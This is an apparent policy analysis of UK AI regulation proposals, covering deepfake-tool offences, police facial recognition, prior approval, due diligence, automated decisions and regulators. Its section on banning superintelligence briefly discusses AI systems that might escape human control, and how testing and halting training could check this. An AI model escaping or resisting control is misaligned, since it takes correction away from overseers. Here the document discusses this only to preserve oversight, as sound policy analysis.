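### Sexual deepfake tools

Ministers have gone furthest on sexual deepfakes of women and girls, which the committee heard about. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt or supply a tool for generating fake intimate images. The offence has been in force since 29 June 2026 and carries a maximum sentence of three years in prison. The law covers programs and online services, and it applies to British people and companies that act abroad. Company directors who knowingly allow the offence can also be prosecuted.

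A court must ask whether a reasonable person would think that the defendant made or supplied the tool for this purpose. Defendants can escape conviction by proving they took all reasonable steps to stop people using the tool to make images without consent. In October the Home Office published guidance for police on the offence, titled *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026).

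According to Rijo, the committee said that UK law has no equivalent to the bans it proposed. That may be true of the items on its list, but the new offence already bans a type of AI tool. It also applies to developers, and prosecutors can act before anyone uses the tool on a victim. Ministers evidently accept that some AI products should be illegal to supply. They disagree with the committee about whether to ban such products one at a time or through a general law.

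The one-at-a-time method was quicker here, since the EU's ban on these tools applied only from 2 December, as the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced. But the government was slower with an earlier offence. In 2025 Parliament made it a crime to create, or ask someone else to create, a fake intimate image of an adult without consent. Ministers did not bring that offence into force until 6 February 2026, according to the online safety charity SWGfL. They acted after a controversy over sexualised images made with Grok, the AI tool on X, according to the law firm Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026). A separate offence covering tools that generate child sexual abuse images was still not in force in August, when the official legislation website listed *Child sexual abuse image-generators* as "prospective".

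The EU's ban is clearer about general-purpose tools. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, it covers tools intended for making these images and any system that foreseeably and repeatedly produces them and lacks adequate safeguards. A general image generator with weak filters could therefore fall under the ban. In Britain, prosecutors would have to prove that the company supplied the generator for making intimate images, which is harder if most customers use it for something else.

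Companies that break the EU ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). One day after the ban began, people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular nudification websites, though a day is too short to judge enforcement (NewsIreland.EU, *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online*, 2026). Companies had to comply before the Commission had finalised its guidelines for the ban, which are open for consultation until 8 January 2027 (Techkoll, *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag*, 2026).

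British ministers are now considering abuse that these laws may miss. On 2 December they opened an eight-week call for evidence on images used to degrade women and girls, including images that are not intimate (the Ministry of Justice's *Call for evidence launched into online image abuse* (2026)). One example is a photograph taken with smart glasses and posted online to shame someone. Such abuse may not involve AI, which supports the ministers' argument for making laws about harms rather than technologies.

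### Police facial recognition

On 4 November, ten days before its reply to the committee was due, the government announced plans for a law on police use of facial recognition. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) promises specific powers and duties for police and other public bodies. A new independent body would take over the work of existing overseers, check compliance and enforce standards. The government also wants the rules for private companies to be consistent with those for the police.

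This would deal with several of the committee's complaints, especially that police forces set their own rules. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, said he had seen differences between forces at recent deployments. His *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) welcomed the plan and said he expected the details in the Police Reform Bill. It also welcomed a promised code of practice for businesses.

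But Webster asked how the law would define necessity and proportionality, who would decide whether a particular use was acceptable, and how anyone would enforce the code on businesses. A strict definition could amount to a ban on most scanning of crowds, while a loose one would give police clearer legal authority to do what they already do. The Home Office said it wanted to support police adoption of new surveillance technology and also maintain safeguards, so a general ban seems unlikely.

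The same framework could apply to emotional inference, since it will cover technologies similar to facial recognition. Webster considered it essential that Parliament be able to add others later. Ministers could therefore restrict emotion-reading software in police stations without an AI Bill. An office worker whose employer scores her mood would depend for protection on the code for businesses, if it covered such software, and otherwise on data protection and equality law.

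### Could a regulator recognise superintelligence?

The ban on very powerful systems has no counterpart among the EU's prohibitions. The Joint Committee on Human Rights questioned Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher at the University of Louisville, on the subject. At that hearing, the chair quoted Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate and leave humans behind.

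The wording could prohibit all artificial general intelligence, on the assumption that any such system risks very serious harm. It could also be read as prohibiting only the systems that carry that risk, which would let a developer build artificial general intelligence if the developer could show that people would stay in control. The second reading is more practical, but it depends on somebody being able to measure the risk.

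That is difficult because a ban on development has to apply before a model is trained, and developers do not know exactly what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. Legislators could use a rough substitute, such as the amount of computing used in training. When the EU adopted its Act in 2024, it presumed that a general-purpose model posed a systemic risk if its training had taken more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. But a more efficient training method might produce a dangerous model below any such threshold, and many models above it might be harmless.

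A threshold is a better reason to examine a model than to ban it. A regulator could require developers to report large training runs, test the model at intervals and stop training if it showed signs of escaping control. Someone would still have to decide how much risk is too much. Almost any frontier model might carry some risk of serious harm, and the business committee found that Britain has no agreed definition of acceptable harms. Unless the law defined them, the ban could cover every frontier model or none.

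Burnham's principle that humans must always keep control of AI gives some support to the committee's ban. Releasing a system that people cannot direct, or step in to correct when it goes wrong, would violate the principle. But a developer could fix the system or keep it in a secure laboratory, so the principle does not require a ban on building it. It does seem to require the developer to show that people control such a system before anyone releases it. That would be a form of prior approval, and Reynolds has already opposed mandatory testing before release.

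Narayan told Labour's conference that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, so he would find it hard to object to the aim of banning it. A real prohibition would also give his claim a proper legal basis.

### How prior approval would work

According to Rijo, the approval requirement would cover both providing and deploying a high-risk system, so a company might need permission to sell face-matching software and a police force might need separate permission to use it. Approving the product alone would not be enough, because the same software is far less intrusive at an airport gate, where a traveller presents a passport, than at a political demonstration.

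Computer Weekly reported that Ofcom and the data protection and equality regulators cannot approve AI products in advance, so the AI Bill would have to create that power and set out a procedure. A supplier might submit test results showing how often the system made mistakes and for whom, along with a description of its intended use. The regulator could then approve the system, refuse it or attach conditions, such as a limit on where police could place cameras.

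Updates would complicate advance approval. A medicine stays the same after approval, but a developer may change a model every few weeks, and a change that improves accuracy overall could reduce it for one group. Requiring new approval for every change would be very slow, but requiring it only once would leave people relying on tests of an old version. A sensible law would probably let developers make minor changes freely and define which changes require new tests.

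Delay is the most serious drawback of requiring approval in advance. Ministers can point out that some patients waiting for scan results might benefit from AI that a regulator has yet to approve. However, diagnostic software already has to meet medical device rules before sale, so the AI Bill could exempt products that a specialist regulator has checked. Delay also does more harm in some cases than in others. If a council has to wait six months for software that flags suspicious benefit claims, its staff can keep checking claims as they do now.

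The EU's experience is more worrying for the committee. The EU lets developers of most high-risk systems assess their own compliance, which is a lighter requirement than a regulator's approval. Even so, in July 2026 it postponed the core rules to December 2027 and August 2028, nine days before the first of them were due to apply, according to the news site ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act's Clock and Bans Nudification Tools* (2026). The law firm Paul, Weiss noted that the new dates are fixed even if the technical standards are not ready. A British regulator would need its own standards before it could approve anything, and it would also have to judge each application. The committee's plan looks feasible if the high-risk list is short and the regulator has time limits for its decisions. If the list is long and the regulator has few staff, delays in approval could amount to a ban.

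### Live facial recognition at a football ground

Suppose police point cameras at supporters arriving for a match, hoping to find wanted people. The club has its own cameras at the turnstiles to spot supporters it has banned.

Under British law, neither the police nor a football club needs a regulator's permission to use facial recognition. The police rely on general powers and their own written policy, within the limits of human rights, equality and data protection law. The Court of Appeal enforced those limits in 2020, when it ruled against South Wales Police partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The Human Rights Act does not normally bind a football club, so supporters depend mainly on data protection law, which sets strict conditions for identifying people by their faces. Anyone wrongly identified by either system would have to complain afterwards.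 The government's planned law would give the police clearer duties and a stronger overseer, and would give the club a code of practice.

Under the committee's scheme, the consultation would first have to settle whether scanning a crowd is an inappropriate use of biometric data. The answer might well be yes, since the committee included scanning faces in public without consent among the harms it had heard about. In that case, both sets of cameras would be illegal. If not, they would probably count as high-risk systems. The supplier would need approval to sell the software, the police and the club might each need approval to use it, and supporters would have a right to know about it.

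The EU Act treats the police much more strictly than the club. A ground counts as a public place even though supporters need tickets, so police could scan faces there only if national law allowed it and only when strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- searching for a missing person or for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- preventing a terrorist attack or a specific and imminent threat to life or safety;
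- finding a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years.

A search for a kidnapped child could qualify, but a general search for pickpockets could not. According to *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, the police would also have to assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system and get permission from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency they could start scanning and request permission within 24 hours, but if it was refused, they would have to stop and delete the data. They could not take action against a supporter just because the software had matched his face.

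None of this would apply to the club's own cameras, because the EU ban covers only law enforcement. The club could use them only if EU data protection law allowed it. The Act's rules for high-risk systems would add duties, but not before December 2027.

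## Duties on those who build and use AI

Besides prior approval for the sale or use of high-risk AI systems, the Joint Committee on Human Rights wants everyone who builds or uses such a system to have a legal duty to prevent harm. It also wants people to know when AI has helped to make a decision about them. Ministers say existing law already does much of this.

### The due diligence duty

A due diligence duty is a legal duty to look for, assess and prevent foreseeable harm. Rijo reported that the Joint Committee on Human Rights' plan would place this duty on everyone in the supply chain who designs, develops or deploys a high-risk system. According to the committee's press notice, how much each company had to do would depend on its role and how serious the risk was.

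The duty would cover how carefully a company behaves, so a careless company could breach it before anyone was harmed. A company that tested its system properly and fixed what it found might meet the duty even if the system later treated someone unfairly. Similarly, under the UN's 2011 guiding principles on business and human rights, companies should find out what harm their work may do, act on it and check whether the action worked.

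Grading the duty by role makes sense because developers and deployers can see different problems. A developer knows what data went into its model, while a deployer knows the people affected and often supplies the data about them. Mary-Ann Stephenson, chair of the Equality and Human Rights Commission, gave the Joint Committee on Human Rights an example of a fault in a deployer's data. The tax authority, HMRC, had tried to identify people who had left the country but were still claiming child benefit. In 63% of the cases, the claimants had not left permanently. Some might have come back over the land border from Ireland, and others had never taken their flight. A developer testing the software before sale would probably not have noticed this, but HMRC could have checked a sample of cases before acting on the rest.

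The committee's main concern is that developers have too few duties. The consultancy Handley Gill told the inquiry in September 2025 that many developers' contracts try to shift all liability to the customer, who often cannot judge the risk. It thought this might encourage developers to innovate but could discourage customers from adopting AI. It argued that if a medical AI system performed badly for one ethnic group, the developer should be liable as well as the hospital that bought it.

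If an Act required developers to test for bias, they could not use a contract to escape that duty unless the Act allowed it. Two companies could still agree which of them would pay for a mistake.

### The EU's version

The Joint Committee on Human Rights thought the EU AI Act "may provide a useful point of departure" for deciding what the duties should cover, with changes to suit the UK. The barrister Louise Hooper had told the committee that the Act set out reasonably well what producers and deployers must each do. Janis Wong of the Law Society added that many British companies would have to follow it anyway, because it applies to foreign companies that supply AI in the EU or whose systems produce results used there. Similar duties in the UK would save those companies from doing the same work twice.

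The EU Act places most duties on the "providers" of high-risk systems, which are the companies that put those systems on the market under their own names.

| Stage | Provider's main duties | Deployer's main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Manage risks, check training data for bias, write technical documents, assess compliance | Choose competent people to oversee the system; for public bodies and some others, assess the effect on fundamental rights |
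| Information | Give deployers clear instructions | Tell workers and people subject to decisions that it is using the system |
| During use | Monitor performance, correct faults, report serious incidents | Follow the instructions, use suitable data, keep logs, report problems |

A deployer that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or modifies it substantially, takes on the provider's duties. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, including telling companies that build on a model what it can and cannot do.

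The law that postponed the rules for high-risk systems took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. The rules apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, education and migration, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus* lists hiring tools among the stand-alone systems and calculates the delays as 16 and 12 months respectively.

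PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* explains that EU legislators wanted the necessary standards and support to be ready before the duties applied. The committee is therefore recommending duties that no company has yet had to carry out. Britain could learn from the EU's mistakes if it waited until 2028, but people harmed in the meantime would have to rely on existing law.

The EU has also had to deal with a problem that a British Act would face. A company cannot check whether its software rejects Black applicants more often unless it knows which applicants are Black, and data protection law restricts the use of that information. The July amendments give companies a wider legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Hooper had complained in December 2025 that the EU Act let producers use sensitive data for this purpose but not equality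 bodies, whose job is to find discrimination. A British due diligence duty would need to specify who may hold the data and what else they may do with it.

### Telling people that AI is involved

The committee wants anyone who deploys a system that significantly affects people to say when they are using it. They would also have to give "a full and comprehensible explanation of what it is being used for", according to Rijo. The duty would apply whether or not a human took part in the decision, which would fill the gap Ellen Lefley of JUSTICE described.

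A company could satisfy a weakly worded transparency duty with a line in its privacy policy saying that it may use AI to improve its services. Hooper told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that she was "really fed up" with people who called for transparency without saying what it was. She wanted organisations to disclose that they use AI, what they put into it, what they do with it, and that they have tested the results for human rights breaches.

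Even a good notice can leave someone without an easy way to complain. Stephenson described an Uber Eats driver who could not log on to work because facial recognition software did not recognise him. The software was worse at recognising Black faces. He knew which technology was causing the problem, but he had great difficulty finding any way to complain short of going to court, which he could afford only because the EHRC supported him. A notice would have helped him more if it had also named a person with the power to restore his access.

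The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is the government's existing disclosure scheme for its own use of AI. Central departments must publish a record of each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts directly with the public. William Malcolm of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that his office used and endorsed the standard.

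Compliance has been poor. The Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that departments had published only 33 records by January. Departments have published more since, but Hooper said in December 2025 that some uses of algorithms were still missing, and Handley Gill also complained of late and missing records. Hooper recommended putting the standard into law. This would be one of the easiest proposals for ministers to accept, since it would only make their existing policy enforceable.

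Even a complete set of records would not show a claimant that officials had used a tool on her case, because each record describes a tool in general. The requirement also does not cover private companies, so it cannot help someone whose employer or bank uses AI.

### Automated decisions after the 2025 Act

UK data protection law has special rules for significant automated decisions. A decision is significant if it has a legal effect on a person or affects them in a similarly serious way, as refusing someone a job or a loan usually would.

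Before the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, an organisation could generally make such decisions only if they were necessary for a contract with the person, the law authorised them, or the person gave explicit consent. An organisation can now use most of the usual legal grounds for handling personal information, including its own "legitimate interests", which it must weigh against the interests of the people affected. This wider choice does not apply to decisions that rely on the most sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

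In return, the organisation must provide four safeguards. It must tell the person about the decision and let them put their side, ask for a human to intervene, and contest the decision.

Hooper said that campaigning organisations thought the Act had weakened people's protection. Narayan was right to tell the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the safeguards survive, but the Act leaves people to do more to protect themselves. An employer that wanted software to reject applicants used to need one of three specific justifications first. Now it can usually go ahead, and each applicant has to object afterwards.

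Baroness Chakrabarti asked Narayan whether there were any areas of life in which computers should not make decisions about people. He said the use of personal data was unlikely to be proportionate and fair in a number of areas, but he did not name any, so an organisation would have to work out for itself whether it was in one of them.

More guidance should come from a code of practice on AI and automated decision-making, which the Act requires the ICO to produce. Malcolm said in February 2026 that his office was still working out what the code would cover and was waiting for the government to lay the necessary regulations. He hoped to collect examples of practical safeguards for different situations.

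### Why a human in the loop is not enough

All four safeguards depend on whether a decision has "meaningful human involvement". If a person plays a meaningful part in the decision, the special rules do not apply and the organisation need not offer any of the safeguards.

The committee wrote that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop, someone who checks or approves a system's output, does not make the involvement meaningful. According to *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026), the committee thought the reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the output. Tom Crick is chief scientific adviser at the culture department, which now runs the Government Digital Service, but he wrote in a personal capacity.

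Suppose a recruiter has four hours to review 400 applications that software has recommended rejecting, or 36 seconds for each. If she sees only a low score, and her manager expects her to accept it, she will probably agree with the software almost every time. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias. Accepting the software's advice also spares her from having to justify extra work and lets her blame the software for any mistake.

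Crick argued that a reviewer also needs permission to disagree and the practical power to do so in the time available. He cited Green's 2022 review of 41 policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms. Green found that the policies often relied on oversight that research suggests people cannot provide reliably, and that they could also give false reassurance about a flawed system. This evidence supports the committee, but also suggests that better training and more time would not always be enough.

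The present rule gives employers an incentive to add a recruiter who approves every rejection, because they can then claim that their decisions are not automated and stop telling applicants about their rights. The claim is wrong in law if the recruiter's role is a formality, but an applicant would find it very hard to discover that. The committee's disclosure duty would remove much of the incentive, because employers would have to disclose their use of AI whether or not a recruiter approved the decisions.

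Ministers could act on this recommendation without an AI Bill. The 2025 Act lets them make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, defining when human involvement counts as meaningful. The regulations could require, for example, that the reviewer has seen the application itself and has the authority to reach a different result. The government's *AI Playbook* for its own staff already calls for a human to validate high-risk decisions, so ministers would find it hard to object to the principle.

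The committee's point is that an organisation should not be able to avoid the safeguards by employing someone who does not really judge anything. It is not claiming that humans judge better than computers. A stricter test would not guarantee better decisions, since recruiters have prejudices too.

### The government's answer on design

Baroness Chakrabarti also asked Narayan how Britain manages risks while a company is designing and developing an AI system. He told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that developers are subject to data protection law, the Human Rights Act, the public sector equality duty and the Equality Act. He added that AISI often speaks to regulators such as Ofcom.

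This list is weaker than it sounds, since the Human Rights Act and the equality duty do not normally bind private companies. The Equality Act applies mainly to employers and service providers, so it may not cover a company that only sells a model to other businesses. Of the four, only data protection law clearly applies to a private developer at the design stage, and only if the developer uses personal data. The government was more accurate in its written evidence, where it said that "organisations deploying AI remain accountable for discriminatory outputs", an arrangement the committee wants to change.

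Data protection law requires companies to build privacy into a product from the start. Malcolm told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that working with developers at that stage was among the most effective things the ICO did. Companies must also assess the risks of certain uses of personal data in advance, and consult the ICO about higher-risk ones. Malcolm accepted that there were open questions about regulating foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products depend on.

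Product law adds little protection. Hooper said that product safety law does not necessarily protect human rights, and that it is unclear which AI systems count as products. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products only when they cause death, injury or damage to property, so someone who loses a job or a benefit because of biased software cannot claim under it.

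The government has more control over its own purchases. Narayan said that departments use standard contracts with mandatory clauses on matters such as privacy and fairness, though he conceded that these are only as good as the people who enforce them. Private employers have no such contracts. In a 2025 debate on AI at work, a peer recalled a minister's promise to work with unions and employers and to promote best practice (Parallel Parliament, *Employment Rights Bill*, 2025). The Institute for the Future of Work wanted a law requiring organisations to assess an algorithm's impact before using it. Best practice will help at companies that already want to behave well, but it gives rejected applicants no right they can enforce.

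### A rejected job applicant

One of the fictional examples in Lord Holmes's *AI Regulation Report* (2025) is a graduate who kept applying for jobs without getting an interview. The graduate feared that automated shortlisting was discriminatory but did not know how to appeal. A fuller version of the case shows how the committee's proposals would fit together.

An American company develops a general-purpose language model. A British vendor adapts it to score CVs, using records of people its customers have hired. A retailer in Leeds buys the tool and interviews only the highest-scoring applicants. The tool gives low scores to people with career gaps, which disadvantages women because more women than men have taken time off to care for children. A woman with a four-year gap applies for a job as a manager, and the retailer rejects her.

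The fault could lie with any of the three companies. The American model may have associated career gaps with unreliability from the start. The vendor may have strengthened the association by using the records of mostly male managers. The retailer may have made matters worse by setting a very high cut-off and telling its recruiters to ignore everyone below it.

#### Who is liable today

The applicant's best claim is against the retailer, for indirect sex discrimination under the Equality Act. She would not have to show that the retailer meant to discriminate or knew how the tool worked. The retailer could defend itself by proving that its method was a proportionate way to pursue a legitimate aim, which would be hard if a career gap was a poor guide to how well someone could manage a shop.

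She would probably have no claim against the vendor unless it had acted as the retailer's agent or knowingly helped it to discriminate. A claim against the American developer would be even harder, because she has no contract with it and English courts rarely award damages for negligence when the only loss is financial. The retailer could try to recover its money from the vendor, but the vendor's contract may exclude that.

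#### What she can find out and prove

If the software made the decision alone, the retailer should tell her so and let her contest it. If a recruiter played a meaningful part, the retailer does not have to offer those safeguards. She can still ask for a copy of her personal data, which should include her score, but she would first have to suspect that a score existed.

Her own score would prove little. Suppose 500 men and 500 women applied, and the tool selected 70 men and 30 women for interview. The success rate would be 14% for men and 6% for women, which would be strong evidence of a disadvantage. The retailer and the vendor could calculate those figures in minutes, but the applicant would see only her own rejection. A tribunal could order the retailer to disclose the figures once she had brought a claim, so she might have to bring one before knowing whether the figures supported it.

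#### What the committee's scheme would change

Hiring tools would very likely count as high-risk, as they do in the EU. The vendor would then need a regulator's approval to sell the tool, and the retailer might need approval to use it. The table shows how the other duties might apply. The committee has not set out these duties in this detail, so the last column is one reasonable way to grade them.

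| Company | Liability to the applicant today | Likely duty under the committee's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| American developer | Almost none | Test the model for common biases and tell customers about its limits |
| British vendor | Only in limited cases | Compare results for men and women before sale and after each major update |
| British retailer | Liable for discrimination | Check results for its own applicants, give recruiters time to disagree, and tell applicants about the tool |

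The greatest benefit would come before the woman applied. If the vendor had compared success rates, it would probably have found the problem and could have set the software to ignore career gaps. That correction would have helped applicants to every company that used the tool, whereas a successful claim against the retailer might change nothing at the vendor's other customers.

She would also know that the retailer had used AI, and the companies' test records could support her claim if the law let her see them. But a due diligence duty would not by itself entitle her to compensation from the vendor. Parliament would have to decide whether individuals could sue for a breach or whether only a regulator could act. If only a regulator could act, the retailer might remain the only company she could sue.

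The American developer might refuse to let anyone use its model for hiring in Britain. The vendor could then look for another model, so the refusal would probably lead to a change of supplier rather than the loss of all such tools.

### Small firms, overlapping rules and trade secrets

The committee wants to avoid unjustified burdens on business, but it would grade due diligence by a company's role and the level of risk, not by its size. A vendor with five employees could have some of the heaviest duties if it adapts a model for a high-risk purpose. This is defensible because a small vendor with 200 customers can harm far more job applicants than one large employer that builds a tool for itself. The vendor can also spread the cost of testing across those customers.

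Small employers have a better complaint, because a café that buys a hiring tool cannot test it properly and may get too few applications for the results to mean anything. A sensible Act would let the café rely on the vendor's tests as long as it followed the instructions. Lord Holmes argued in *Amendment 148*, a speech on employment law, that any duty on employers to report their use of AI should be proportionate. He proposed that each employer have an officer responsible for AI, but said this need not be bureaucratic. In a café, the owner could simply include a sentence about the tool in the job advert.

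Google's concern about duplicated rules is partly justified. A retailer may already have to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it uses a hiring tool, and a separate human rights assessment would repeat much of it. The government could avoid this by letting companies use one document for both. New duties on developers would duplicate less, because the retailer's assessment does not require the American developer to test anything. On the whole, the concern justifies keeping new duties on deployers short, but it does little to justify having none for developers.

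Companies also say that disclosure would expose their trade secrets. Hooper urged the Joint Committee on Human Rights not to be "hoodwinked" by this argument. She said that a company can tell the public that it uses AI and has tested the results without revealing commercial secrets, and that the commercial courts already protect confidential material by dealing with it in separate hearings. In the retailer's case, the most useful figures are the success rates of men and women, and publishing them would not help a competitor copy the software.

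Some disclosures would be more sensitive. Hooper explained that developers can write software to be fair to individuals or to groups, but very rarely to both. A hiring tool might give two people with identical CVs the same score, yet select fewer women overall. Correcting that might mean treating some identical CVs differently. She regarded such choices as political and wanted companies to explain them. It is hard to see why a company should make that choice for thousands of applicants without telling anyone, even if it would prefer to keep it private.

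### Who should have to prove discrimination

One submission to the inquiry, *Written evidence (RAI0087)* (2026), proposed a "reverse burden of proof" for victims of algorithmic discrimination, which would require the company to prove that its system had not discriminated. The submission also called for mandatory bias assessments of high-risk systems.

Under the Equality Act, an employer already has to show that it did not discriminate, but only once the claimant has proved facts from which a tribunal could conclude that it did. In 2021 the Supreme Court confirmed in *Royal Mail v Efobi* that the claimant must prove those facts first. The claimant in that case was a postman who had applied unsuccessfully for more than 30 jobs within the company. The proposal would make the most difference at this first step, where the woman in Leeds would struggle.

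The argument for the change is that the companies hold the evidence and can analyse it cheaply. The argument against it is that any rejected applicant could make an employer pay to defend a claim, even if its software was fair. Some employers might then go back to recruiters who read CVs quickly and keep no scores, which would make bias even harder to detect.

A compromise would reverse the burden of proof only when a company could not produce the test results that its due diligence duty required. An employer with good records could then defeat a weak claim early, while one that had never checked its tool would have to prove the tool was fair. Vendors would also have a commercial reason to test, since employers would want the results before buying.

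Handley Gill suggested that Parliament consider a different incentive, letting companies avoid liability if they met minimum standards for responsible AI. This would give small firms certainty, but it could leave the applicant worse off. Today the retailer is liable for unjustified indirect discrimination even if it was careful. If due diligence became a complete defence, she could lose a job because of a biased tool and get no compensation, as long as every company had done its tests. Parliament could avoid this by letting compliance protect a company from a regulator's fine but not from a claim by someone it had harmed.

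## A single AI regulator or the existing watchdogs

The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants Parliament to create a single, independent regulator for AI. Ministers would rather rely on existing regulators. Three of these gave evidence to the committee. None asked for a new body, though they all lack the power to refuse permission for an AI product before it goes on sale.

### What the new regulator would do

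A statutory regulator is a watchdog that an Act of Parliament creates, with legal powers to inspect, order and punish. In its press notice, the Joint Committee on Human Rights said this one should:

- act as the central point of contact for anyone with concerns about a use of AI;
- monitor AI harms and risks;
- set codes of practice and transparency requirements;
- punish wrongdoing by AI providers.

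The regulator could also pull systems off the market, Rijo reported, and it would presumably handle prior approval.

The power to order a system's withdrawal may protect people better than a fine, which a large company can pay while its faulty software keeps scoring people. But withdrawal could leave a council with no way to process claims. Sir Desmond Swayne asked Narayan in February what would happen if a public service turned out to be using AI unlawfully. Narayan assumed that enforcement would run alongside a move to another system, and agreed that services need a backup. A regulator would need the power to set a deadline for withdrawal as well as to order it immediately.

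Sobel, the committee's chair, said the regulator should also "set policy". That is more contentious, because ministers normally set policy and answer to Parliament for it. But government departments use AI to look for benefit fraud, and a regulator that took orders from ministers could hardly police those departments. Parliament could resolve this by setting the main rules itself and making the regulator's codes subject to its approval.

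In its summary, the Joint Committee on Human Rights complained that "no single body co-ordinates regulation of AI". The summary did not propose abolishing any existing regulator, so the new one would probably work beside them. The Act would then have to say which regulator takes charge when their responsibilities overlap, as they would whenever an AI system used personal data.

Other organisations have proposed similar bodies, with less emphasis on enforcement than the committee. Policy Connect's *An Ethical AI Future* recommends a central body with strong authority, whose functions would include bringing the existing regulators together and making sure they have enough resources. The civil society group ECNL asked the inquiry for an independent agency to continuously assess risks and guide developers and deployers, according to its *Innovation thrives when rights come first*.

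The Joint Committee on Human Rights discussed AISI in a separate part of its report, straight after the part on the regulator, which suggests it sees them as two bodies. Parliament could make up for AISI's lack of powers by giving it some or by letting the new regulator demand access to models.

### What the existing regulators can do

At least 13 regulators have some responsibility for AI. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Ofcom and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) explained their roles to the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 4 February 2026. The table is based mainly on the transcript, *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026).

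| Regulator | Responsibility | Powers that matter for AI | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICO | Personal data in any part of the economy, from training a model to a health app | Investigations and fines; new powers to require technical reports and compel witnesses | Cannot act where no personal data is involved; no veto before release |
| Ofcom | Communications, including online safety | Large fines; it can ask a court to restrict access to a service | Covers only the services and harms named in law; no powers over how developers build models |
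| EHRC | Equality in Great Britain; human rights in England and Wales, and partly in Scotland | Can demand the data behind a system that may discriminate; can support court cases | Weaker powers on human rights than on equality; very little money |

The ICO's new power to require technical reports could be especially useful. William Malcolm of the ICO said an outside expert would write the report and the company would pay for it. The ICO could then find out how a developer had built and tested a model without employing all the specialists needed itself.

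Andrew Breeze, who works on online safety technology at Ofcom, could not immediately think of anything outside the remits of all three regulators. But he said that some AI chatbots and image generators were at the edge of Ofcom's remit or outside it. He added that Ofcom has no power over legal misinformation unless it harms children, and he knew of no other British organisation that does. Parliament had deliberately left it out of the Online Safety Act, and a new regulator could not close that gap unless Parliament reversed that decision.

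At the same hearing, Sobel asked who regulates technology that infers people's emotions. He also asked about AI agents, and Malcolm answered only that question. Data protection law probably covers most emotion-inferring software, because it analyses people's faces or voices. Still, if an MP could not get a clear answer from three regulators, an office worker whose employer scored her mood would have little chance of finding the right regulator.

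### Money and staff

Stephenson, the EHRC's chair, said its budget had been £17.1 million since 2012, when that was the minimum it needed to do its legal duties. She described this as a 35% cut and expected only a small increase for the coming year. If her figure is right, restoring the budget to its 2012 value would cost about an extra £9 million a year. The EHRC has also taken on more work, such as gender pay gap reporting.

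Stephenson said that with more money, the EHRC could examine the use of AI in social security and criminal justice, where regulation is weaker than in healthcare. Police facial recognition is an example of why this would be worthwhile. She told the committee that the software used with the national police database had produced false matches for Black women at a rate of up to 9.9%. Lefley's earlier evidence had compared Black women with white women but gave no error rate. The EHRC already had the power to demand data about such a system, but it lacked the staff to look for problems across the public sector.

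Ofcom is better resourced, with about 100 technology experts and 60 specialists in AI and machine learning when it gave evidence. Breeze said the regulator had the resources to keep up, though the speed of change was its biggest challenge. Ofcom estimated that 150,000 services fell under its online safety rules, or 2,500 for each AI specialist. Malcolm gave no figures for the ICO, but said it worked within its budget and concentrated on cases where it could have the most effect.

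The three regulators therefore made different complaints. More money would clearly help the EHRC, but it would do less about chatbots outside Ofcom's remit and would not give the ICO a veto.

### Did the regulators want a new one?

Baroness Chakrabarti told the three witnesses that the committee had received a lot of evidence in favour of an AI regulator. Breeze said that if there were a coordinating body, Ofcom would want it to delegate matters within Ofcom's expertise. Stephenson said that the government should first give the existing regulators enough money to do their own work and to work together, though she accepted that some areas might need additional regulation. Malcolm did not directly answer the question about an AI regulator.

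Computer Weekly reported that the regulators favoured a coordinating body over a "super-regulator". This goes further than the transcript, in which Breeze discussed how a coordinating body should work but did not ask for one. A new body could also take over some of the regulators' work and compete with them for money, so their evidence is more useful on what they can and cannot do than on whether to create one.

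### The government's alternative

When Narayan gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 25 February, members did not ask him directly about a single regulator, but he described Britain's system as "primarily sector-led rather than sweeping across the economy horizontally". In a written answer of 28 April 2026, he argued that AI has so many applications that regulators should usually step in when an organisation puts a system to use. A regulator that knows hospitals can judge a diagnostic tool better than one that also has to understand policing, banking and recruitment.

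This view predates the present government. In 2020 the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister on ethical standards, concluded that Britain did not need a new AI regulator. But it thought existing regulators were unlikely to cope without guidance from a central body, according to Legal Futures' *Standards committee backs AI “regulatory assurance body”*. Before the 2024 election, Greg Clark, then chair of the Commons science committee, also said it was right to work through existing regulators. He told Computer Weekly, however, that they had too little money compared with big developers, and that the next government should be ready to legislate quickly if they lacked powers. Governments have followed the advice against a new regulator more closely than the accompanying advice on guidance, funding and powers.

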